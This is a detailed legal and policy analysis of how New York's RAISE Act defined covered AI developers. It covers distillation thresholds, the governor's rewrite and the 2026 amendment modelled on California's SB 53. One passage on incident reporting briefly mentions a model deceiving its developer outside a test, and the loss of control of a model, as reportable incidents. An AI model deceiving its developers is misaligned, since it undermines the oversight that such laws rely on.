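### What counted as distillation

The definition of knowledge distillation stayed the same from March to June. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Engineers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student.

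In supervised learning, a model trains on examples with target answers, which in distillation come from another model, called the teacher. Because the definition included the teacher's output, it covered companies that could only query the teacher as well as those with access to its weights. It applied whether or not the teacher's owner had agreed.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning fit the definition. Most engineers would not call it supervised learning if the teacher only grades the student's attempts, so a developer could have relied heavily on a teacher this way and stayed outside the definition. But many developers would use both methods on the same model, and the text set no minimum share of training that had to be distillation.

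The text did not explain how to measure size either. The number of parameters is the natural measure, but leading labs often keep it secret, so a developer outside the lab might not know whether its student model was smaller than the teacher. A student as large as its teacher fell outside the definition, regardless of how much it had learned from the teacher.

Similar capabilities could mean similar results on a few tasks or on all of them. On The Cognitive Revolution, Bores described a student model that performed similarly to the original and was just as broad. On that reading, a small model that had learned from a frontier model only how to write database queries would not have counted. The text named no tests and didn't specify how close the two models had to be.

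The teacher model also had to pass the main test itself. Suppose model A passed the main test, one company distilled model B from A, and another company distilled model C from B. B could be a frontier model. Even if C was nearly as capable as A, it could not be one unless its training also used A's output directly.

Because of this requirement, any change to the main test could also change which distilled models were covered. On 9 June, the drafters limited compute cost to the final training run. Any model whose cost fell below $100 million as a result no longer qualified as a teacher, so models distilled from it were no longer covered. Falling compute prices would have had the same effect. Anyone distilling another developer's model would also have struggled to find out whether it qualified, because that depended on the developer's own cost estimate, which no version of the bill required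 it to publish.

### DeepSeek and the $5 million figure

Bores told the podcast that the distillation branch was "largely in response to DeepSeek", the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had drawn wide attention that January. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's output. When Labenz asked what would be lost by deleting the branch, Bores said the bill would then not cover anything like DeepSeek. He wanted it to apply to the leading companies and also to those that followed them, especially overseas.

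He did not think the branch would cover the DeepSeek model that had prompted it. By his account, DeepSeek had trained that model on OpenAI's o1, which did not qualify as a teacher because its own training had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The branch was meant for later models distilled from larger teachers.

DeepSeek therefore clearly influenced the branch, but it is unclear whether it influenced the $5 million figure. Labenz recalled a reported training cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek's V3 model, and a $5 million floor would put such a model just inside the definition. Neither Bores nor Gounardes seems to have said that this was why they chose the figure. When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, mentioned only the $100 million threshold. The law firm podcast *Checking in on Recent AI Regulatory Efforts*, from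 Paul, Weiss, suggested that the distillation provision kept the Act up to date with more efficient training while sparing startups and academics. This reading by outside lawyers is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the floor was $5 million rather than $2 million or $10 million.

Bores's interview with Labenz suggests why the drafters added the $5 million minimum in June. When The Cognitive Revolution published the interview on 20 May, the bill still counted distilled models at any cost, but Bores told Labenz that a distilled model had to cost at least $5 million to count. He may have been describing what he meant the bill to do, or a revision he already had in mind. The 9 June print brought the text into line with his description.

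### What moved on 9 June

In the March and 3 June texts, the $5 million figure was part of the developer test. The passed text moved it to the model test.

| | March and 3 June texts | Passed text |
|---|---|---|
| When a distilled model is a frontier model | At any compute cost | Only if its compute cost exceeds $5 million |
| What a large developer must have trained | A frontier model costing over $5 million | Any frontier model |
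| What it must have spent on frontier models | Over $100 million | Over $100 million |

Dropping the $5 million figure from the developer test had no effect, although it looks like a widening. Under the passed text, every frontier model costs more than $5 million, because it either meets the $100 million test or is a distilled model above the new floor, so anyone who has trained a frontier model meets the old condition.

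The new floor in the model test removed cheap distilled models from the class of frontier models and their cost from the developer's total. It could therefore only narrow the definition of a large developer.

The table below applies both versions to five invented companies. All the distilled models have teachers that pass the main test, and each model's cost is the cost of its final run.

| What the company has trained | Frontier spending before 9 June | Large developer? | Frontier spending after | Large developer? |
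|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $150 million model that passes the main test, and a $1 million distillation of it | $151 million | Yes | $150 million | Yes |
| One $6 million distillation and a hundred at $1 million each | $106 million | Yes | $6 million | No |
| A hundred and ten distillations at $1 million each | $110 million | No, none costs over $5 million | $0 | No |
| Seventeen distillations at $6 million each | $102 million | Yes | $102 million | Yes |
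| $100 million of specialized models that fail the main test, and a $200 distillation | $200 | No | $0 | No |

The company in the first row is a lab with a flagship model and a small, cheap version of it. Under the earlier texts, the lab needed a safety protocol before deploying the small version, had to keep records of its tests, and had to report a theft of its weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the passed text, the lab was still a large developer, but it had these duties only for the flagship.

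The lab could not have escaped all its duties by keeping the flagship private and selling only the small model. Using a frontier model counted as deploying it, unless the use was to train or develop "the frontier model". Using the flagship to train a different model doesn't seem to fit that exception, especially when the new model costs too little to be a frontier model itself. If it doesn't, the lab would have needed a protocol for the flagship before it began distilling. That protocol had to cover whether someone could use the flagship to create "another frontier model" in a way that increased risk, but a $1 million distilled model no longer met that description.

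A cost floor is a poor way to identify dangerous distilled models, because the definition already requires the student to have capabilities similar to the teacher's, and a student that reaches them for $1 million is no safer than one that cost $10 million. It is a better way to distinguish serious products from experiments. A lab might distill its flagship dozens of times while looking for a good small version. Under the earlier texts, each attempt that came close enough to the flagship's capabilities was a frontier model, and the lab needed a protocol before using it for anything beyond the exempt purposes.

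The company in the second row, which only distills, went from owing every duty in the bill to owing none on 9 June, because $100 million of its $106 million stopped counting. The third row shows that the old $5 million condition already protected companies that made only cheap distilled models. The company in the second row had lost that protection by making one model that cost more.

Zvi Mowshowitz asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distillations had cost over $5 million. It answered that probably none had, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. It predicted that by 2029 about six American companies would train frontier models from scratch and about six more, perhaps starting with Cohere, would make distillations costing over $5 million. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, but even if it proved right, the six distillers would not necessarily be large developers, because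 each would also need to spend over $100 million on frontier models to qualify.

### The hedge fund and the startup

The last row of the table comes from a reader of Mowshowitz's article, who worried about the version without a floor. In the reader's example, a hedge fund has spent $100 million training specialized models, at least one of which cost $5 million. An intern then spends a couple hundred dollars distilling Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which the reader thought might exceed 10^26 operations. The reader considered the $5 million floor very important because it would keep the bill from affecting the fund.

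The bill did not cover the fund even without the floor. The fund's specialized models were not frontier models, so the money spent on them did not count, and its counted spending was about $200. The fund also did not meet the old $5 million condition, which required the model costing more than $5 million to be a frontier model. The intern's project did produce a frontier model if Behemoth passed the main test, but the bill placed no duties on a person who had a frontier model without being a large developer.

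The example would work if the fund's other models were frontier models. The 2025 texts did not require a frontier model to be general-purpose, so a trading model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of $120 million would have qualified, making the fund a large developer before the intern arrived. The $5 million floor would then have helped the fund less, by exempting it from writing a safety protocol for a $200 model.

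Burgher Gray, a law firm, made a similar mistake after Hochul had signed the bill. Its *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) described a startup with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation, and concluded that the startup would need a written safety and security protocol. A distilled model costing slightly more than $5 million would be a frontier model, but the startup would have to spend about $95 million more to become a large developer, so it would remain outside the Act even if it spent all its capital on distillation.

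The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers, raised a broader objection the day after the amendment. It warned that startups could lose access to open models if leading developers restricted their releases, partly because of obligations on "AI derived from frontier models". Much derived AI was never within the distillation branch. For example, a startup that downloads an open model and adjusts it for customer service makes a modified model of the same size, and Bores told Labenz that the branch did not cover such modifications. A large developer might still have released fewer models because of its own duties, and the $5 million floor would have done little to prevent that, since it exempted only distilled models that cost less than that amount.

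### Whom the branch could have reached in 2026

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on its Claude models. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime as replying that the whole industry uses distillation.

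The American government also accused Chinese companies of distillation. In July Michael Kratsios, a Trump administration technology official, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September U.S. agencies named six companies in a joint advisory (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). At the end of that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

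By then, the 2026 text had dropped the distillation branch. But the disputes involve the kind of company Bores had described, so they are a good test of what the branch could have done.

Claude Fable 5 would probably have met the teacher requirement, given how much Anthropic spends on computing. The $5 million floor is less certain, because the cost of a distilled model could mean two things. Bores spoke of spending $5 million on the process of distillation, which could mean just the stage that uses the teacher's answers. The passed text, as the New York State Senate printed it, refers to the compute cost "for such model", which suggests the model's whole final training run.

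A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes 32 billion tokens in all. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so a student using 50 billion parameters at a time would need:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 10^22 operations

At $1.20 to $2.40 per 10^18 operations, the range from Epoch AI's assumptions, that costs $12,000 to $24,000. If the exchanges were a hundred times longer, it would still cost less than $2.5 million. The students from this campaign would therefore have been below the floor if only the distillation stage counted, but could easily have been above it if the whole final run counted, including the student's own pre-training. The wording better supports counting the whole run, although a company that started from someone else's open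 model could have argued that it never paid for the pre-training.

The low share of teacher output also makes it unclear whether distillation "produced" the model. A company could argue that most of its model's ability came from its own data and methods. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations and others saw no evidence of distillation. New York's attorney general would have needed evidence of distillation to enforce the branch, since a company that denied distilling would also have denied having a frontier model.

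For most of these companies, the hardest threshold to reach would have been the $100 million total. Suppose a new DeepSeek distilled a model from a qualifying teacher for $6 million and offered it to New Yorkers. The result would be a frontier model, but the company would have no duties under the bill until it had made sixteen more at the same cost. Only a distiller with a large budget could fit Bores's statement to Labenz that a future DeepSeek would have to meet all the bill's requirements.

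MiniMax's final training runs cost roughly $32 million by Epoch AI's estimates, so even if all of them had been qualifying distillations, the company would have reached less than a third of the $100 million threshold. The total had no time limit, so MiniMax could have crossed the threshold later. Of the accused companies, Alibaba had the most obvious means to spend $100 million on distilled models, but it is unclear from the accusations whether it did. If Alibaba had trained a single model that met the main test, it would have been a large developer even without the distillation branch.

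The distillation branch would have applied equally to American companies. In July, Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported China's counter-accusation. An American model distilled from a Chinese one would have counted only if the Chinese model had passed the main test, which included a compute cost of over $100 million at American cloud prices. A Chinese model that cost less would not have qualified, however useful it was for distillation.

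## The dispute over who was covered, and the governor's rewrite

When the legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025, opponents were already arguing that it would burden small companies. The next day Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that New York could apparently impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, and that this put smaller companies at risk. Anthropic had taken no official position on the bill, according to *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025). Gounardes told Zeff that the criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. Bores replied to Clark that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million on compute for the final training runs of frontier models.

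### Whether small companies were covered

Bores described the developer test accurately, except for the rule on companies that buy a frontier model outright. A startup that paid to use Anthropic's models, or trained small models of its own, had no duties under the bill as passed.

Clark's criticism of the fines was better supported. The passed text set the same maximum for every covered developer, whatever its size, and for those just above the $100 million threshold it was about twice what the March percentages would have allowed. The text did tie each penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court had reason not to impose the full $10 million for a paperwork error.

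A developer with few staff or little revenue could also be covered, but only once it had spent over $100 million on frontier models. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from October 2025, gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which may have been doing large training runs without any revenue.

In *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*, a web page urging Hochul to veto the bill, the American Innovators Network made the much broader claim that "every startup will eventually be covered". The network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, argued that this would happen because the $100 million threshold added up costs over a company's entire life and included all the research behind its models.

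The total indeed had no time limit, so spending from earlier years counted. But it included only the final training runs of frontier models, so a startup whose models all failed the model test would add nothing to it. The group also warned that more organizations would reach the threshold as training became more efficient, although under the cost condition cheaper training takes models out of the definition. It warned that the law applied to distilled models costing $5 million, but did not mention that their developers also had to exceed the $100 million total.

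Transformer found that the network had lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and had bought almost $60,000 of Google advertisements against the Act, which Google had displayed more than six million times. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, also backed the push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Bores told Transformer that some Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest changes to his early drafts and were later among the bill's loudest opponents.

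Other statements are harder to check because they concerned several bills at once. In June the network sent legislators a memo against the RAISE Act and other AI bills, warning that educators and domestic violence support providers could face legal trouble for using AI, according to City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). After the session, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) objected that the RAISE Act and other bills would burden "especially startups and smaller companies" and keep finance and medicine from adopting AI. Those warnings may have been fair to some of the other bills, but the RAISE Act gave no duties to a teacher, bank or hospital that used someone else's model.

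### Effects on companies outside the definition

Some opponents argued instead that the act would hurt small companies indirectly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the AI Alliance worried about startups that build on openly published models. Their objection depends on whether the covered developers would stop releasing such models, which can't be determined from the definitions.

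The drafters had already reduced the risk to those developers on 9 June. In the 3 June print, published by the New York State Senate, a harm caused by someone else counted against a developer if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the passed text, such a harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design, security or safety protocols could have prevented or reduced the harm. A day after that change, the AI Alliance still called foreseeability and prevention "untested concepts".

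The AI Alliance also objected to the 10^26 threshold because smaller, more efficient models already competed with the largest ones. That is a reasonable criticism of using compute to measure risk, but it implies that the bill covered too few models rather than too many.

NetChoice, another trade association, asked Hochul to veto the bill but did not dispute the thresholds. In its letter, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), it complained of conflicting state laws, liability for other people's misuse, compelled speech, and vague standards such as "unreasonable risk". These complaints would have applied regardless of which developers the bill covered.

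### The governor's redline

On 29 September 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a shorter list applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Hochul sent New York legislators her proposed changes, known as a redline, on 9 December. They replaced the whole RAISE Act with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky reported the proposal in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, citing two people who had reviewed it. Both objected to losing the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and to a rule that required incident reports only after harm had occurred. They also objected to the new definitions. One said that dropping the distillation branch "just let China off the hook",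 and the $500 million revenue threshold would exempt developers that had built powerful models but earned little.

The redline replaced spending with revenue in the developer test, and removed the cost condition and the distillation branch from the model test. News reports mostly mentioned the revenue threshold, and some mentioned distillation. The removal of the cost condition got much less attention, although it was the only change to the definitions that could bring new companies under the act.

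Hochul's office said New York's approach should be "a model for the nation". Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, argued for copying California more fully in WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill* (2025). If both states had the same law, she said, "There would be a de facto national standard." President Trump added to the pressure on 11 December with an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered burdensome.

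Supporters of the bill suspected Hochul had other motives. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just released an ad attacking Bores over the Act, and one of Lapowsky's sources thought the ad had scared her. David Dayen of The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who both wanted changes to the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. But supporters of the bill had held one too, and her spokesperson said donations did not affect her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

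### The December bargain

Legislative leaders rejected an exact copy of SB 53. Hochul's office presented the redline as a final offer, and a veto looked likely for several days, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*. A veto would have left New York with no law, while California's law would still have applied to the same large companies.

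The two sides reached a deal by 19 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gives the fullest account of what the legislators recovered. The table below combines it with the text of the amending bill and reports on the redline.

| Provision | Passed text | Governor's redline | Agreed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | Developers with over $100 million in compute costs on frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in the redline |
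| Distilled models | Covered separately above $5 million | No separate rule | As in the redline |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases | 72 hours |
| Reporting on a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Required | Not required | Required |
| Safety plan | Protections, with testing described in detail | The developer's general approach | How it "handles" each risk, in detail |
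| Maximum fines, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million for any violation | $1 million and $3 million |

The legislators also secured a new office in the Department of Financial Services, with broader authority than California gave its regulator. Bores said the result proved SB 53 was "merely a first step" rather than an upper limit.

All these gains concerned duties, fines or enforcement. The sponsors had wanted to keep the compute cost test, and City & State listed it among the major components they lost. There is no report of Hochul offering a compromise on coverage, such as a lower revenue threshold or a spending test alongside the revenue test, but the talks were private, so someone may have proposed one.

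The public arguments also centered on developers' duties. Lobbyists told Hochul that the release ban was vague and could stifle innovation, according to WRVO. Dayen's list of the redline's changes did not include the coverage test. The revenue threshold seems to have come with the rest of SB 53 rather than in response to a specific complaint about the $100 million tests.

The coverage test may also have been the hardest part for Hochul to give up. New York could require faster reports than California and still have much the same law, because a company could meet both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. With a different coverage test, the two states would have regulated different sets of companies, undermining the main argument for copying SB 53.

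### The approval memorandum

In her memorandum on signing the bill, Governor Hochul wrote that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The criticism fits duties such as implementing "appropriate safeguards", which Hedger had also called vague. It fits the coverage tests less well, because they were the most specific part of the bill.

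Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's subsequent summary of the agreement. She listed safety frameworks with standardized criteria, incident reports within 72 hours, and the new office. The agreement would also let a developer explain the limits of its knowledge when an incident involved a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. She did not mention revenue or compute cost in the quoted passage. The only sign of a change in coverage is her use of the term "frontier developer", which appears nowhere in the bill she was signing.

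The bill Hochul signed in December was the version the legislature had passed, with its $100 million tests intact. The clearest evidence is the amending bill that Gounardes introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeals the article added to state law "as proposed in legislative bills numbers S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B". The legislature would have had no reason to repeal the old definitions if Hochul had signed the agreed ones.

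### Conflicting accounts of the law

Hochul's office announced the agreed terms on the day she signed the bill as passed, so reporters described those terms. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, wrote that Hochul had signed a different version from the one passed in June. Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, had already reported, correctly and citing the New York Times, that she signed the original bill and that lawmakers would make her changes the following year.

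Specialists gave conflicting answers about who was covered. Andrews wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by the privacy association IAPP, that the law "covers companies with more than USD500 million in revenue". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's December article gave the $100 million spending test and contrasted it with California's revenue test. Andrews was describing the agreed terms. The firm used the signed text for coverage but the agreed terms for the maximum penalties, which it gave as $1 million and $3 million.

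Other lawyers combined the two sets of definitions. On 2 January 2026 the law firm Jones Walker explained that the signed statute used compute costs and that a $500 million revenue requirement would replace them. But the firm still used the old definition of a frontier model, including the $100 million cost condition and the distillation branch. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, an article from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues also combined the revenue test with the distillation branch, but left out the cost condition. They noted that the final amendments were not yet public and that they were relying on reports.

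The two invented companies introduced earlier show how much these accounts differed. Both trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, but company A spent $150 million on its model and has little revenue, while company B spent $60 million and has $2 billion in revenue. A third, company C, also has $2 billion in revenue, but its only model, distilled from another company's qualifying model, cost $6 million and was trained with 10^25 operations.

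| Source of the definition | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed text | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Agreed terms | Lighter duties | All duties | Not covered |
| Andrews | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Davis Wright Tremaine | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Jones Walker | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Levi and colleagues | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

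Jones Walker's version would cover company C, which neither text covered, and exclude company B, which owed every duty under the agreed terms. The mistake is understandable, because reports of the deal had described a new developer test, and a reader who had only the signed statute would naturally add the revenue figure to it and leave the model test unchanged.

Older versions of the bill added to the confusion. The law firms Jones Walker and Davis Wright Tremaine both described a duty to commission annual independent audits, but the drafters had deleted that duty on 9 June.

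The amending bills, introduced in early January, finally gave lawyers the agreed wording. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* distinguished the two texts as the "Signed Act" and the "Amended Act". Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told the publication that he did not think anyone in state government regarded the signed text's March 2026 start date as real. He advised developers to keep complying with California's law and follow the amendment's progress in Albany, because if it failed, they would have to prepare for the signed text.

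## The 2026 amendment: California's tests in New York law

Bores introduced the amendment in the Assembly as A9449 on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced the identical S8828 in the Senate two days later. The Senate passed S8828 58 to 1 on 28 January, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*.

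### The new definitions

In the text printed by the New York State Assembly (2026), coverage depends on four definitions, each built on the one before. Here, C is the number of operations used to train a model, and R is the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year.

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, meant to produce general output, and adaptable to many different tasks.
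- A frontier model is a foundation model with C greater than 10^26.
- A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer with R greater than $500 million.

The foundation model requirement is new to New York. Under the 2025 texts, a stock-trading model could have qualified if it was large and expensive enough. A model trained only on market data to predict prices would probably fail all three parts of the new requirement, and failing one is enough to exclude it. A model built for programming but trained on much of the public internet would be harder to classify. Its data are broad and people could adapt it to many tasks, so its developer would have to argue that it was not designed for "generality of output". The Act sets no measure for any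 of the three parts, whereas the main test in the 2025 texts was purely numerical.

Under the 2026 text, the total for computing power includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. This settles the earlier doubt about whether reinforcement learning counts.

A developer can meet the definition even after releasing a model. As Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out, later training could push a model over the threshold even if its pre-training did not. If a lab released a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then used another 10^25 to improve it, only the improved version would be a frontier model.

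The rule lists what the count must include but not what it excludes. Failed runs and small experiments seem to fall outside the count, because they are neither the original training run nor later changes to the model it produced. Computing used to generate synthetic training data is as hard to classify as it was in 2025.

### Whose computing, and from when

The definitions are harder to apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 10^24 more. The modified model is a frontier model because its total includes both amounts. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, and the second company has used only 1% of the threshold amount, so on the better reading it has no duties.

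The opposite reading is possible because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which count the original training run and don't expressly exclude a run that someone else carried out. On that reading, anyone who trained a large open model slightly further would be a frontier developer, and the words about the person's own use would have almost no effect. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. It is clearer that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine concludes.

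Counting only a person's own computing leaves a gap. If one company trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another continued training it with 7 × 10^25 more, the result would be a frontier model, but neither company would have used enough computing to be a frontier developer. This gap doesn't exist if the companies were cooperating, because the Act treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person.

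Under the amendment, a person becomes a frontier developer when training begins. That is earlier than under the passed text, which gave a new developer no duties until it had finished a model, but later than under the March text, which covered companies still preparing to train. A company that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day because it intends to use enough computing. If it abandons the run after 4 × 10^25 operations, it has not used enough and no longer intends to, so it seems to stop being one.

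### Revenue and affiliates

The revenue test adds up the gross revenue of the developer, any company that controls it, any company it controls, and any company under the same controlling owner. The Act does not limit the total to revenue from AI or from New York. A lab with $20 million in revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if a retailer with $3 billion controls it. An investor's revenue counts only if its stake gives it control, a term the Act does not define.

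The 2026 text applies its revenue test anew each January, so a company can gain or lose the heavier duties because of one year's sales. Under the text passed in 2025, spending on training accumulated indefinitely, so a company that had become a large developer remained one. The 2026 text gives no grace period, so a frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million in December must have a published safety framework on 1 January.

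### What the legislature removed

| Passed text | 2026 text |
|---|---|
| A frontier model must cost over $100 million in compute, unless someone distilled it from another | No cost condition |
| A distilled model counts if it costs over $5 million | No separate rule, so it counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations |
| A large developer must have spent over $100 million on frontier models | Revenue decides who has the full duties |
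| A person who buys all rights in a frontier model becomes its large developer | No such rule |

The 2026 amendment removed the definition of compute cost along with the cost tests, so the questions about published prices and final training runs no longer affect which developers New York's law covers.

The amendment also removed the rule about buyers, a change that Cooley's comparison of the two laws doesn't mention. A company that buys a finished frontier model isn't a frontier developer, because it has not trained the model. The seller remains one because it "has trained" the model. If a company buys the whole lab, the lab is still the person that trained the model, but the buyer becomes its affiliate, and the buyer's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold.

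Some comparisons credit the amendment with changes it did not make. Cooley says the amendment ended annual audits and employee protections, and that the old developer test required spending over $5 million on one frontier model. The drafters had removed all three provisions on 9 June 2025, before the bill passed. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists the computing threshold among the amendment's additions, although every version since March 2025 had used 10^26 operations.

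### Two tiers of duties

The passed text had one class of covered developer, and every member of it had the same duties. The 2026 text has two.

| Duty or penalty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
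| Alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| No materially false or misleading statements about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
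| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties under section 1427 | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

The basic transparency report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. A developer can put this information in the longer document, often called a system card, that many labs already publish with a new model. A smaller frontier developer can complete the report without testing whether its model is dangerous.

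"Deploy" now means making a model available to someone else, so a smaller developer that keeps its model for its own use never has to publish a report. If it releases the model, it has to decide for itself when a later version is "substantially modified" and needs a new report. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it makes that decision.

Incident reporting applies to both tiers, but the 2026 text covers fewer incidents than the passed text. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Only one category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity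 Law Report that even a very small increase in risk might have been reportable under the signed text.

### The penalties name only large frontier developers

Section 1427 allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties "where a large frontier developer" fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have duties corresponding to three of these four violations, but the section provides penalties only for large ones. A smaller developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law without risking a penalty under section 1427.

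The penalty wording came from California. California's penalty section, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, also begins with "a large frontier developer" and lists the same four failures. Its maximum is $1 million for every violation, and New York added the higher maximum for repeat violations.

Law firms have described the Act's enforcement provisions differently. Davis Polk (2026) noted that the Act provides for no enforcement against frontier developers that make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That is accurate for smaller developers, and the Act also provides for no enforcement over their transparency and incident reports. For large frontier developers, section 1427 covers all the prohibited statements. Davis Wright Tremaine listed the fines among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers and described them as starting at $1 million,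 but $1 million is the maximum for a first violation.

The smaller developers' duties may still be enforceable in some cases. The Act preserves remedies under existing law, and New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek court orders against businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently. One missed report might not meet that standard. The 2026 text rules out private lawsuits based on violations of the Act.

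### How closely the coverage follows SB 53

New York's legislature copied California's SB 53 closely, even including "wildfire forecasting and prevention" in its findings on the benefits of AI. Apart from numbering and cross-references, the definitions that decide coverage, from "affiliate" to "large frontier developer", match the California text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws. A developer that has worked out its status in California has therefore mostly worked out its status in New York.

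The clearest difference is that New York kept its clause limiting the Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no equivalent. Morrison Foerster suggested that California's law might therefore apply outside the state. Cooley added that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside California. The difference may be small in practice, since a model offered across the country is available in both states.

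New York also exempts some institutions that SB 53 covers. The first exemption is for accredited colleges and universities in New York State, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. The 2025 texts exempted universities anywhere, so the 2026 amendment would have ended the exemption for a Californian university that trained a frontier model for research and offered it to New Yorkers.

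The second exemption covers the Empire AI consortium, a public-private research partnership, and a related institute. The March bill had not mentioned Empire AI, despite its opponents' complaint. Unlike the university exemption, this one does not have an academic research condition. It does not cover a company that trains its own model on the consortium's computers.

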